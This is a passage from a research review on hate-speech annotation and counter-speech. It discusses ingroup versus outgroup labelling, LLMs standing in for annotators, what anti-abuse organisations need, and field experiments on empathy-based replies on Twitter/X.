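People who had faced or fought gendered abuse labelled all the posts for Uli, so its data can't show whether outsiders would have labelled them differently. Zeerak Waseem studied that question in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016) by comparing feminist and anti-racist activists with crowd workers. The crowd workers called more posts hateful, and programs trained on the activists' labels performed better. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) grouped American annotators by self-described identity and gave every group the same comments. Identity made a statistically significant difference to how they labelled comments about identity groups.

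### Three members and three outsiders

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) made the comparison on a larger scale. They paid 828 people in the United States to rate 6,822 posts, each about one of eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim or LGBTQ+ people, or women. Three members of the group (ingroup annotators) and three other people (outgroup annotators) rated each post, which produced about 40,000 ratings.

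Everyone rated posts from 1 to 5 for how toxic, offensive or harmful they were to the group. "Toxic" is broader than "hate speech" and includes general abuse and stereotypes. The researchers counted scores above 3 as toxic.

Suppose six people rate the comment about three headscarves at one school:

| Annotators | Ratings | Average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Muslims | 5, 4, 2 | 3.67 | Toxic |
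| Three others | 1, 2, 2 | 1.67 | Harmless |
| All six | 5, 4, 2, 1, 2, 2 | 2.67 | Harmless |

Averaging all six ratings reverses the Muslim raters' judgment. So does a majority vote, because only two of the six people rated the comment above 3. A program trained on the combined label would learn to classify the comment as harmless.

In the real data, members and outsiders labeled 27.5% of posts differently. Outsiders more often saw harm that members did not, especially in posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans may have become more sensitive about these groups and therefore overestimate harm to them. In posts about Asians, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. In posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common.

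Outsiders' labeling errors can hurt the group. If outsiders miss harm, abuse stays online. If they see harm where members see none, a program trained on the outsiders' labels may remove members' posts about their own lives.

The researchers also showed annotators 4,302 versions of the posts inside short conversations. This reduced disagreement about posts on Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups. Some posts about Muslims, women and Black people looked harmless alone but toxic in a conversation, while posts about the other groups more often went from looking toxic to looking harmless.

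### How well do detectors match members' labels?

The researchers held back 669 posts for testing and treated the members' ratings as correct. They then compared existing programs with two models, LlamaCitizen and GemmaCitizen, which they had trained on members' ratings of the other posts.

| Program | Accuracy | F1 for toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 58.6% | 20.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 63.6% | 32.2% |
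| Llama Guard 3 | 68.7% | 56.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.2% | 69.6% |
| GPT-o4-mini | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1, before training | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| GemmaCitizen | 74.7% | 71.2% |
| LlamaCitizen | 75.2% | 71.8% |

LlamaCitizen was 5.5 percentage points more accurate than the best existing program, GPT-o4-mini, but its F1 was only 0.6 points higher. The two scores together show why, because they reveal how many toxic posts each program found:

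toxic posts found = F1 × errors / (2 × (1 − F1))

GPT-o4-mini made about 203 errors on the 669 posts, so it found 0.712 × 203 / (2 × 0.288), or about 251 toxic posts. By the same calculation, LlamaCitizen found about 211, which is 40 fewer, but it raised about 76 fewer false alarms. Someone who wants a strict filter on her own screen, as many of the activists consulted for Uli did, might prefer GPT-o4-mini.

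Perspective API found only about 36 toxic posts, although the test set must have contained at least 251. The researchers had set it to flag only posts that scored 0.7 or more, and a lower threshold would have caught more.

### Should members' labels be the standard?

Suvarna and colleagues argue that detection should treat ingroup labels as the gold standard. To support this, they trained Llama 3.1 on the same posts with three different sets of labels:

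| Labels used for training | Agreement with members on the test posts |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outgroup | 72.3% |
| Majority of both groups | 74.9% |
| Ingroup | 75.2% |

Training on outsiders' labels alone brought 8 of the 10.9 points of improvement, so most of the gain came from training on posts of this kind, regardless of who labelled them. Using members' labels instead added another 2.9 points, or about 19 of the 669 posts. Members' labels beat the combined labels by only 0.3 points, or two posts, which could easily be chance.

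The test also favours members' labels, because it counts an answer as correct only if it matches theirs. The model trained on outsiders' labels might well have scored higher if the researchers had used outsiders' ratings as the correct answers. A higher score is therefore evidence of closer agreement with members, but not evidence that members were right.

The researchers reply that whether a comment is toxic has no single correct answer, because people's perception depends on their community and experience. This is a good argument when the question is about harm to a particular group. If a school wants to know whether the headscarf comment hurts Muslims, it makes sense to ask Muslims. The argument is weaker for other questions, such as whether a platform should delete the comment, because deletion also affects its writer.

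They also tested LlamaCitizen on three other collections of posts, one of them based on Facebook's rules. Its average F1 was 68.0%, compared with 64.7% for Llama 3.1 before training, so the training helped beyond their own test. But they didn't report these results for the model trained on outsiders' labels, which might have improved just as much.

GPT-3 wrote the posts for an earlier dataset called ToxiGen, and GPT-4o chose the clearest ones and wrote the conversations. Members judged about 85% of these conversations realistic, and the researchers removed the rest. Still, the results may not apply to real abuse, which can include new slang, private jokes and references to recent events. The researchers recommend using real conversations in future.

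Each post also has only one target group, which causes problems for people who belong to two. The headscarf comment would probably go to Muslim annotators, two-thirds of whom were men. If it went to women instead, 93% of them would be Christian. The head teacher's view might be missing from both groups.

Members earned at least $16 an hour for sessions of about 25 minutes. The researchers wrote the question and chose the scale and the groups, so members were at most consulted. A Muslim annotator could give the headscarf comment a 5 but had no way to say that the question should also mention women.

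### How much do members disagree with each other?

ModelCitizens measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, as Uli's team did. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and researchers usually consider 0.80 high. It ranged from 0.30 for posts about LGBTQ+ people to 0.47 for posts about women. An alpha of 0.30 means that annotators disagreed 70% as much as they would have if they had labelled at random, and 0.47 means 53% as much.

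Suvarna and colleagues don't give separate figures for members, so these values may combine disagreement between the two groups with disagreement within each. They do show that three ratings are an unreliable measure of any group's judgment, which makes the 27.5% figure harder to interpret.

Suppose 70% of members and 70% of outsiders would call a post toxic. A majority of three randomly chosen people from either group will then call it toxic about 78% of the time. Three members and three outsiders will therefore reach opposite verdicts on about 34% of such posts (2 × 0.78 × 0.22), even though the two groups hold the same views. Real posts are often less contested, and the two groups' ratings did differ significantly, so part of the gap is real. To measure that part, the researchers would need to know how often two sets of three members disagree with each other.

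In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) directly studied disagreement among members. They chose three slurs that some Black people, LGBTQIA+ people and women have reclaimed, meaning that they use the words among themselves with pride or affection. For each slur, six to nine members of the relevant community labelled 100 posts.

Agreement, measured by alpha, was never higher than 0.33 on any question. Members agreed most about whether the word was meant to insult. They agreed less about whether a moderation program should report the post, with alpha between 0.17 and 0.20 if they assumed the writer belonged to the group. One trans participant didn't use the slur for gay men because they felt it belonged to gay men who were not trans. Two annotators disagreed about a joke involving lemonade because only one recognised the reference to Beyoncé.

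Chance and colleagues conclude that ingroup labels alone are not enough for a reliable standard. Their sample was small and came from networks of people who work in AI, and reclaimed slurs without context are unusually hard to label. Members would probably agree much more often about a death threat. Still, a team that recruits three members and takes their majority label can't assume that label reflects the community's opinion.

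Maximizing alpha would also be a mistake. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, warns that teams can raise their agreement scores by removing annotators who disagree. In the invented example, dropping the Muslim annotator who gave the headscarf comment a 2 would make the data look more reliable but hide a real opinion. It would be better to record that two of the three Muslim annotators found the comment toxic and let the people who use the data decide how to handle the disagreement.

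### What a majority vote removes

Most datasets keep only the majority's label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examines the effect of this practice in HateXplain, where three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all three workers thought the post was at least offensive and disagreed only about whether it was hateful.

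The workers had highlighted the words that influenced their decisions. In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, the words both people highlighted made up at least half of all the words either had highlighted. These pairs had noticed much the same thing but disagreed about where offence becomes hate, so careless reading is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

The researchers trained models in three ways. The first model learned from the majority's label, which is the standard method. The second learned from the share of annotators who chose each label, so a two-to-one vote became 67% and 33%. The third learned to predict how each of 106 annotators would label a post, then averaged those predictions. The first two models matched the majority's label on about 80% of undisputed posts and 58% of disputed ones. The third did worse on disputed posts, matching 55% of them.

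This was a poor test of whether the alternatives preserve minority views, because it counted a model's prediction as wrong when it matched the outvoted annotator's label. HateXplain also has no information about the annotators' identities. The outvoted annotator may have belonged to the targeted group, or may simply have been stricter than the other two.

*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) analyses the judgements of 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Women, Black, Asian and Hispanic people, and lesbian, gay and bisexual people were all more likely than others to want the same comment removed. Women wanted more comments removed than men did, even though they didn't find them more toxic. A dataset that records only toxicity ratings would miss this difference.

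Chen and Lee then simulated teams of 20 moderators. For each comment, one randomly chosen team member who had rated it decided whether it stayed up. They measured how much this moderation reduced the toxicity that each group perceived. As the share of men in the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%.

Choosing moderators in proportion to the population did not protect all users equally. LGB users remained less protected than others until about 40% of moderators were LGB, far above LGB people's share of the population. When five moderators decided by majority vote, the share needed rose to about 70%. Under the same rule, about 60% of moderators had to be Black for Black users to be as well protected as white users.

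These are simulations, and no platform works exactly like this, but the result follows from the group's small share of annotators. If Muslims are 5% of a country and 5% of its annotators, a majority vote will almost always go against them when they disagree with everyone else. To give members' views more influence, a project has to recruit more of them for posts about their group, give their votes more weight, or keep their labels separate, as ModelCitizens does.

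### Can a language model stand in for members?

Recruiting members is slow, and labelling exposes them to abuse aimed at people like themselves, so some researchers ask language models to label posts as if they were members. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, told Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label 1,200 ToxiGen posts as, for example, a Muslim or a Catholic. For all six groups studied, the model scored higher when told to label as a member than as an outsider. The researchers see this as a step towards fairer detection.

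Their own figures give reason for doubt. With these simple instructions, Gemini scored best for every group when it had no role. As a "Muslim" it missed 59% of the hateful posts about Muslims, compared with 48% without a role. With more detailed characters, based on Wikipedia articles related to each post, it scored better than it did without a role for four of the six groups. But the articles may have helped more than the characters did, since the detailed white character outscored the detailed ingroup one on posts about Black and Mexican people. The researchers also took ToxiGen's crowd labels as the correct answers, so they never checked whether a simulated Muslim labels posts the way real Muslims do.

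*From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence in favour of models. The study used 120 comments, each of which at least 50 members of the relevant group had judged for themselves, and asked models to estimate, for instance, what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. One estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

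This is less surprising than it sounds, because a few yes-or-no answers are a poor guide to a percentage. If a share p of a group finds a comment toxic and k members answer, the typical error of their average is:

typical error = √(p × (1 − p) / k)

If 60% of women find a comment toxic, estimating that percentage by asking one woman typically gives an error of 49 percentage points, and asking four gives an error of 24. A model that is usually off by 24 points is as accurate as asking four women, so a project that can afford to ask 50 women doesn't need the model.

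The models did worse on smaller and more specific groups. People were better than most models at judging which comments men and non-binary people would see differently. Amin and colleagues say their results are not a reason to replace people, and that some decisions need the affected group's participation in any case.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026), by Occhipinti, Piergentili and CONAN co-creator Guerini, reached a more negative conclusion. It tested 23 models on posts rated by people of known gender, age, race and education, and compared the full spread of ratings instead of the average. When the models were not assigned a role, their ratings were closest to those of white and college-educated annotators. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) found a similar regional bias. On three of its four datasets, models were most like women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and least like men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan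 Africa.

Telling a model to answer as a Black person often made its ratings less accurate. On offensive comments, it moved the ratings of models trained to follow instructions further from those of real Black annotators, equivalent to shifting about 30 in every 100 ratings one step in the wrong direction on a five-point scale. Telling these models to answer as an Asian person or a woman also made them less accurate, by about half as much.

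The models seem to have relied on a stereotype of who takes offence. Black annotators rated the comments as more offensive than average, but the models exaggerated the difference by about half. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet models playing women rated the comments as clearly more offensive. Models without instruction training generally improved when given a role, so Occhipinti and colleagues suspect that instruction training causes the problem. They advise against using simulated annotators instead of recruiting real ones.

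The two 2026 studies used different tasks, and estimating how many women would object to a comment is easier than answering as one of them. Simulated members may also be too similar to each other. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 people. On open questions, models playing some groups sounded more like outsiders imitating the group than like its members. The researchers found no such effect on labelling tasks such as toxicity, but they warn that models tend to give the most likely answer, which hides differences within a group.

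A cautious project could use a model's estimates to choose which posts members read, which would spare them some exposure to abuse. It would still need members' own labels to check the estimates, especially for small communities. Researchers may be most tempted to simulate these communities because their members are the hardest to recruit, but Amin and colleagues found the models least accurate for them.

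## What do affected groups ask for that existing tools do not offer?

Labels show whether a post is hateful, but people who deal with abuse also have to decide how to respond. Dinkar and colleagues asked five British organisations that work against gender-based violence online how they would respond to real posts. Participants wanted to know a lot about the sender and the situation before choosing a reply, but counter-speech datasets leave out almost all of this information.

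### What five organisations wanted to know

Two of the five were Scottish Women's Aid and the Compass Centre, the rural charity whose young activists had survived gender-based violence. The others were End Violence Against Women (EVAW), a coalition that lobbies the government; Glitch, a charity that focuses on online abuse of Black women; and Amina, which runs a helpline for Muslim and other minority ethnic women.

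The researchers collected hateful posts, including some images, mainly from Twitter (now X). In each focus group, they briefly explained how AI can generate counter-speech. Participants then worked through the posts and discussed the best responses while the researchers watched and took notes. The researchers paid the organisations for their time.

Participants asked how old a post was, how many people had seen or shared it, how many followers the sender had, and whether the sender often posted such things. Replying to an old post can draw attention back to it, and replying to a post that hardly anyone has seen may not be worth the risk to the person who replies.

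Participants also considered how well the sender seemed to know the target. Those from Amina and Scottish Women's Aid described abuse in small communities and ethnic minority groups, where the sender often knows the woman personally and may try to isolate her by spreading lies or private images. A witty public reply would do little to help her and might expose more people to the lie.

EVAW's participants suggested that one response could shut down or ignore the sender, offer support to the target, and educate bystanders. Some charities ban engaging with perpetrators, but this would rule out only the part addressed to the sender. Glitch wanted more educational material for young men who feel alienated.

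These findings come from five organisations that work on gender-based violence, all reached through the researchers' own contacts. Groups that deal with antisemitism or homophobia might ask for other things. The researchers didn't test whether replies chosen with this extra information work better.

### One comment, two senders

Suppose two people post the comment about three headscarves at one school, word for word:

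| | Television commentator | Pupil |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 900,000 | 40 |
| Views after an hour | 300,000 | 12 |
| Earlier posts | Weekly complaints about Muslims | Football, until last month |
| Possible reply | "It ends with exam results in August, same as every year." | "Would it bother you if people talked about your sister like that?" |

The replies are invented, but they follow advice from EVAW and the Compass Centre. Their participants preferred sarcasm or shaming for someone with a large following, and a kinder tone for someone without one, who might be a young person at risk of radicalisation. A sarcastic answer may humiliate the pupil, who may then turn to people who share his resentment. A gentle question gives the commentator another chance to perform for his audience.

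A dataset like CONAN labels the topic of each message and the type of each reply, but it contains nothing about the sender or the post's reach. Imagine that it includes this comment 100 times, 70 times from large accounts with a sarcastic reply and 30 times from teenagers with a gentle one. A program trained on these pairs sees 100 identical messages, so it learns:

probability of a sarcastic reply, given the text = 70 / 100 = 0.7

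That probability is the same for both senders. If the program always picks the most common tone, all 30 teenagers get sarcasm. If it copies the mixture of tones, about 21 teenagers get sarcasm and about 21 large accounts get the gentle question, so 42 replies have the wrong tone. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because the new messages would be identical too. Adding a column for the sender's follower count would let the program tell the two kinds of sender apart.

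A follower count is only a rough clue to who runs an account. One with 40 followers may belong to an isolated teenager or to a middle-aged man who has just lost his main account. View counts also change quickly, so a dataset would need the figures from the moment an operator decided how to respond.

### What the datasets leave out

CONAN could not include any of this because people at the organisations invented the hate messages. A dataset of real messages could include it, but the sender's history and the time of posting would make people easier to identify. Broad categories, such as "under 100 followers", would reduce that risk but probably not remove it.

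Dinkar and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of counter-speech and found that about 43% don't mention which group the hate speech attacks. Most of the others name the group but don't use this information in their design, analysis or evaluation. The information is sometimes easy to find. Multi-target CONAN, for example, labels the target of every pair of hate speech and counter-speech, so researchers who reuse it could include that column.

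The method in *Beyond Generic Responses* does use such information, by adding a special marker for the target group to a model's vocabulary. Its replies fitted the context better according to automatic measures and language-model judges. But the method doesn't account for the sender or the post's reach, and the evaluation doesn't show whether members of the groups preferred the replies.

Dinkar and colleagues also knew of no dataset that records whether a reply is addressed to the perpetrator, the target or bystanders. The labels in *Dialogues of Dissent* (2025) come fairly close, distinguishing replies that confront the person who posted the hateful message, dispute its content, or defend the target by describing the target's qualities. But a reply that describes the target's qualities, such as "She is an excellent teacher", could be meant for anyone, whereas "Congratulations on the new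 job, and ignore him" is addressed to the target.

The main datasets don't distinguish kinds of gender-based abuse either, such as harassment by someone the woman knows and dogpiling, in which many people attack one woman at once. Dinkar and colleagues suggest that responding to a dogpile may require many replies, even if they aren't very good. This is one of the better arguments for generating replies automatically, although a sudden burst of similar replies may look like a bot campaign.

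They recommend that new datasets include all this information. Software could collect follower counts, views and the surrounding conversation. Annotators would need training to label the kind of abuse and the people involved, and organisations would have to help identify illegal language and compile local sources of support. Even collecting data with software may be difficult, since Meta and X have restricted access to data that outsiders could once collect.

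More recent projects have added little of this context. The messages that Martone and colleagues wrote for their 2026 dataset have no sender. The team's guidelines for answering hate require a polite and kind tone, so the sarcastic reply to the commentator would probably break them.

Some evidence supports the guidelines' approach. In *The Role of AI in Counterspeech*, Obermaier, Buerger and colleagues (2026) conclude from earlier research that sanctions, which they take to include sarcasm and insults, are less effective than appeals to empathy, reason or shared norms. But someone who mocks a famous commentator may care more about the audience than about changing the commentator's behaviour.

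The browser extension that Schmidt and Koch tested asks about the user's relation to the targeted group, but not about the sender. Developers could add a question about the sender quickly, because a large language model can follow an instruction such as "the sender seems to be about 15 and has 40 followers" without special training. To check whether the model's replies are suitable, they would still need examples that include this context and people who know the situation.

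### What people who reply want from AI

For *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* (2024), Mun, Buerger and colleagues interviewed ten activists who had systematically responded to hate for two to ten years, in countries including Ethiopia, Cameroon, France and the United States. They also surveyed 342 ordinary social media users, almost all American and 83% white. The survey therefore mostly reflects the views of potential helpers, though 45% of participants said they respond to hate equally as allies and as members of a targeted group.

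The survey asked people who had seen hate speech why they sometimes stayed silent:

| Reason | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| A response would have no impact | 73% |
| Others might get angry or send hateful messages or threats | 31% |
| Didn't know what to say | 22% |
| Not enough time | 21% |
| Didn't know how to say it | 17% |

A program that writes replies helps mainly with the last three problems. It doesn't protect people from threats or give them reason to think a reply will make a difference. Some people who tried Schmidt and Koch's tool doubted they would write counter-speech outside the study.

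Activists wanted help much earlier in the process, when they were looking for posts that seemed worth answering. One spent up to two hours on this. Several were interested in a program that would find hate speech for them, but they wanted to control everything that followed. Ordinary users were more willing to hand over the whole job. Some wanted an AI system to reply in their place, or to deal with the angry replies they received.

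Facts were the most popular form of help. In the survey, 66% liked the idea of a bot that posts relevant facts, and 58% thought a tool that suggests facts would be useful. Such tools are suited to countering misinformation, but they would be less helpful against the headscarf comment, which makes no factual claim to check.

Many participants worried that AI would make counter-speech insincere. One survey participant wanted a reply to hate speech "to come from me", because it expressed a moral commitment. An activist compared automated replies to online petitions, which had become so common that people signed one and felt they had done their part. Another activist, based in Cameroon, doubted that models trained on Western data would recognise hate speech there.

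The interviews and the survey date from 2023, and models have improved greatly since then, so participants' doubts about whether AI can be funny or sound empathetic are probably out of date. The objection about sincerity still applies, because the head teacher may value a clumsy message from a neighbour more than a well-written one that nobody meant.

### Should a bot have a gender, and should it admit to being a bot?

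Participants at the Compass Centre all agreed that machine-generated replies should carry a label. One activist in the study by Mun and colleagues feared that a reply "loses all credibility" once people recognise it as automated. If both views are right, labelling a bot's replies would make the bot less useful.

The loss of credibility may be smaller than the activist expected. In an experiment in *Echoes of Norms* (2026), bystanders generally found a chatbot called Civilbot credible, although its shallow reasoning made it less persuasive.

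Mun and colleagues also recommend that bots disclose that they are bots, but they find the rule less clear for replies that a person and a program write together. An operator may change two words of a draft or rewrite all of it. A label such as "written with AI" would apply in both cases, so readers would learn very little from it about who is responsible for the message.

The young activists at the Compass Centre also agreed that a bot should not present itself as female, because people might ignore or belittle its message. Some therefore preferred a male persona, which perpetrators might take more seriously, while others wanted one without a gender. A male persona might well work better in a single exchange, but it would rely on the prejudice the bot is supposed to oppose.

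EVAW's participants feared that bots would reinforce the stereotype of the "feminazi", an insult for feminists, and thought that a humorous persona would be better. Many of the replies researchers have collected are earnest, and so are the guidelines they give to models.

### Disabled users and the limits of a filter

Targets of hate speech may prefer not to reply at all. Heung, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Ignorance is not Bliss*, interviewed 23 disabled social media users in the United States, Canada and Europe about hate directed at disabled people. Fourteen of them were content creators or influencers. The participants then discussed mock-ups of new filters in eight focus groups.

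All 23 participants had blocked harassers. Some also replied, especially when they thought a remark came from ignorance. One participant politely explained to someone that most deaf people dislike the term "hearing impaired". That person thanked him, but others then mocked him in public and in private messages. Many participants thought that replying took too much energy or gave hateful users the attention they wanted.

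Most participants preferred a filter with separate switches for different types of ableism, such as slurs, accusations of faking a disability, and sexual remarks. They liked sliders for the intensity of ableism much less. One man found patronising comments more upsetting than open hate, because he could block open hate but felt obliged to educate people who patronised him. A filter that removes only the most severe posts would still show him the patronising ones.

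Detectors that return a single score don't distinguish between kinds of harm. The ratings in ModelCitizens, for example, record how harmful each post seemed but not what kind of harm it was. Two posts with a score of 4 may need different treatment, even for the same person.

Participants also saw three ways to present a hateful comment: rewritten by AI in milder language, hidden behind a warning that named the type of ableism, or hidden behind a general warning that it was ableist. Most disliked the rewriting, which they found dishonest and patronising, and one called the result "diet ableism". They preferred warnings, which let them decide when to read a comment, though most admitted they would be too curious to leave it hidden.

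Some participants needed to see threats for their own safety. The activists consulted for Uli had wanted its filter to err on the side of hiding too much, but such a filter might hide a message from someone who knows where the user lives. Heung and colleagues recommend that filters notify users of death threats. Participants also suggested exempting friends, who may use reclaimed words such as "cripple", and adding a button to undo mistakes.

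A personal filter also leaves the comment visible to everybody else. Several participants therefore wanted platforms to take reports more seriously and to show the warnings to all users, so that others would learn to recognise ableism.

### When one request gets in the way of another

Organisations that collect evidence want something different. For *Ctrl-F-Resist*, Steffen and Mihaljević (2026) interviewed 15 people from 12 German organisations that monitor the far right and other threats online. The interviewees do not necessarily belong to the groups under attack. Some archive material for journalists and researchers, while others advise people threatened by extremists.

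They did most of their work by hand, following channels on the messaging service Telegram, searching them and saving screenshots. One participant described ending up with a hundred screenshots after trying to capture a single long discussion. For criminal content, a screenshot has to show both the incitement and the account that posted it.

They most wanted better search, including in images, audio and video. Like the Hatemeter operators who had asked for more platforms, they needed to find material before they could use it. Almost all wanted automatic transcription, because a recording may last for hours and contain one relevant sentence.

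Many participants distrusted programs that classify posts automatically. They feared that errors would damage their credibility or make evidence unusable in court, and a missed threat could endanger someone they advised. Steffen and Mihaljević built a search tool for Telegram that also transcribes audio, and participants tried it in two workshops. It met several of their requests, though it also used a classifier to give messages a "conspiracy score".

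The possible responses to abuse can interfere with each other:

| Response | What it can achieve | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to the sender | Challenges the claim in public | More attention for the post and possible attacks on the person replying |
| Block the sender | Gives the target immediate relief | The target may miss lies or threats |
| Report the post | May get it removed for everyone | Evidence may disappear with it |
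| Document the post | Preserves evidence | Someone has to keep reading the abuse |
| Support the target | Helps even if the sender never changes | Bystanders may see no answer to the claim |

People can avoid some of these conflicts by acting in the right order. If someone posts a threat along with the head teacher's address, her association could first save a screenshot that shows the account, then report the post, and then help her block the sender. A tool that offers only a reply box would encourage the association to start by replying, which is the riskiest step.

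Other conflicts remain even when everyone has all the facts. Suppose the association wants to answer the television commentator publicly so that Muslim parents can see someone defending them, but the head teacher would rather let people forget the comment. Both wishes are reasonable, and the parents and the head teacher belong to the same targeted community.

Dinkar and colleagues don't include what the target wants in the information they recommend collecting. A tool could remind the association to ask the head teacher before replying, and asking would take a few minutes. When a comment is about Muslims in general, nobody can ask all of them, so an organisation that replies has to do so without knowing what most of them would prefer.

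## Do systems made with affected groups reduce hate?

A program can write excellent counter-speech without changing anyone's behaviour. A filter like Uli can spare one woman a day of insults while the same number of insults stays online. Whether a system works depends on which of four outcomes people have in mind:

| Outcome | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|
| Quality of the replies | Ratings by professionals, volunteers and crowd workers, in many studies |
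| Time saved | Minutes per reply, as in the Hatemeter trial with its doubtful baseline |
| Behaviour of people who post hate | Deletions and later posts, in randomised experiments on Twitter |
| Wellbeing of the people attacked | Very little; the Twitter experiments did not cover it |

Ratings are the easiest evidence to collect. Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025), in *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, asked 26 volunteers to judge nine replies to each of ten hateful messages. One reply came from Multi-target CONAN. Four language models each wrote two of the others, one from the hateful message alone and one with summaries of UN and EU documents. The volunteers judged the Multi-target CONAN reply effective in 18% of cases, compared with 76% for the best model with the summaries. This is weak evidence about operators' writing, because GPT-2 had drafted more than four in five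 pairs in Multi-target CONAN.

Volunteers who identified with at least one of the targeted groups judged 43% of the replies written without documents effective, compared with 53% among the other volunteers. For replies written with documents, the figures were 68% and 71%. But Damo and colleagues counted a person from any of these groups as an ingroup member for every reply, so a non-Muslim woman's opinion of a reply about Muslims went into the ingroup score. They also point out that the volunteers read each reply in isolation, which can't show how anyone would react to it online.

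### What alliance F contributed

Finding out how people react requires a field experiment, and alliance F, Switzerland's largest umbrella organisation for women's groups, helped bring one about. It launched the Stop Hate Speech project in January 2021. In Achermann (2024), *Hate speech on the net*, its director describes the detector, Bot Dog, as a little dog that searches the internet for hate and brings it back to volunteers, who can then answer it.

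alliance F led the project, according to the Digital Democracy Lab's *Stop Hate Speech*, while a research institute, an IT company and two university groups carried it out with the organisation. That is a stronger position than CONAN's partners had. The project's definition of hate speech was also wider than the Swiss criminal law on the subject, which leaves out sexist insults, as project head Morgane Bonvallat explains in an interview with Leitenberg (2024), *Bot Dog*.

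The labels came from a much broader group. Anyone could sign up and train Bot Dog by swiping left or right on a comment, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss App aims to counter hate speech online*. Bonvallat says that users, students and researchers rated more than 40,000 comments. An alliance F employee quoted in Deutsche Telekom's *Countering hate speech on the internet with Bot Dog* gives figures of 1,200 volunteers and about 300,000 comments, so the two may be counting different things. Women influenced the detector mainly through the organisation in charge of it, rather than through the labelling.

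alliance F's part in the experiment is harder to pin down. Gemperli, in *Empathy-Based Counter Speech Can Reduce Hate Speech*, a University of Zurich article, describes a collaboration in which alliance F uses the results to improve its own messages. The scientific paper, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, thanks alliance F for a campaign that "inspired this project". All of its authors worked or studied at universities, and they credit themselves with the design. They modelled the replies on what anti-hate organisations already did, but it is unclear whether alliance F chose any of them.

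The experiment also dealt with racism and xenophobia in English, not sexism in German or French, and the researchers found the tweets without Bot Dog. It therefore did not test the detector that alliance F came close to owning, in Delgado and colleagues' terms, or replies written by women for women. DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities, describes plans for a further experiment on Swiss Twitter using the project's own detector, which would come closer to such a test.

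### Does empathy change what people post?

Hangartner and colleagues searched for slurs, checked the tweets by hand and randomly divided 1,350 senders into four groups. Of these, 538 received no reply. The others received one public reply from an account that revealed nothing about its owner's gender or ethnicity:

- **Empathy (259 people):** a message about how the tweet affects the group, such as one beginning "For African Americans, it really hurts"
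- **Warning (269 people):** a reminder such as "Hey, remember that your friends and family can see this tweet too"
- **Humour (284 people):** a picture of an animal with a caption asking the sender to stop tweeting

Over the next four weeks, people in the empathy group sent an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets than people who received no reply, a drop of about a third. They were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet. Warnings and humour had no clear effect.

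The evidence for empathy is weaker than it looks from these figures. The researchers measured six outcomes, so one could look good by chance. After they corrected for this, the p-values for deletion (0.053) and the number of xenophobic tweets (0.112) were both above 0.05, the usual limit for treating a result as unlikely to be due to chance. A joint test of four outcomes did favour empathy (p = 0.017). But people in this group also sent about 92 fewer tweets of any kind, and the xenophobic share of their tweets did not clearly change, so some of them may simply have tweeted less.

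Several of the same researchers ran a larger experiment the following winter, reported in *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025). They studied 2,102 people, most of them probably in the United States, who had sent xenophobic tweets, and replied to 1,470 of them. Some replies asked the sender to imagine being a member of the targeted group and reading the tweet. Others asked the sender to remember being attacked on Twitter, and others mentioned a friend from the group who had received such tweets. The rest only expressed disapproval.

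Of the people who received no reply, 5.1% deleted their tweet. The figure was 8.7% for the three kinds of reply that conveyed a minority's perspective, and this difference easily passed the correction for several outcomes (p = 0.012). It is the firmest result from either experiment. It means that an organisation would have to send about 28 replies for one extra deletion:

replies per extra deletion = 1 / (0.087 − 0.051) ≈ 28

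The deletion rate was 6.6% after disapproval alone. Xenophobic tweets made up 0.3% of later tweets after a perspective message and 0.6% after no reply. Both results could be due to chance.

The replies may also have influenced bystanders. Tweets answered with a perspective message received an average of 0.9 further likes, versus 2.0 for tweets without a reply, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.080). Deleted tweets can't receive likes, but if they were as popular as the others, the extra deletions would account for less than 0.1 of the drop.

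The researchers made up the accounts, so the friend in these replies wasn't real. Neither paper mentions asking African Americans, Asian Americans or anyone else what a reply about their feelings should say. Outsiders can apparently write a reply that gets a few more people to delete a racist tweet. Members of the targeted group might write a more effective reply, but the experiments didn't test that.

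### When a language model writes the reply

These experiments used stock messages, but an operator normally answers a particular post. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) tested whether replies tailored by a language model would work better. In June and July 2024, they replied to hateful posts on X (formerly Twitter). Some people received a reply that Meta's Llama 3 had written for their post, others received one of several stock messages, and the rest received no reply. Both kinds of reply either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences. The analysis covers 2,664 people across all the groups.

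| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Stock, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
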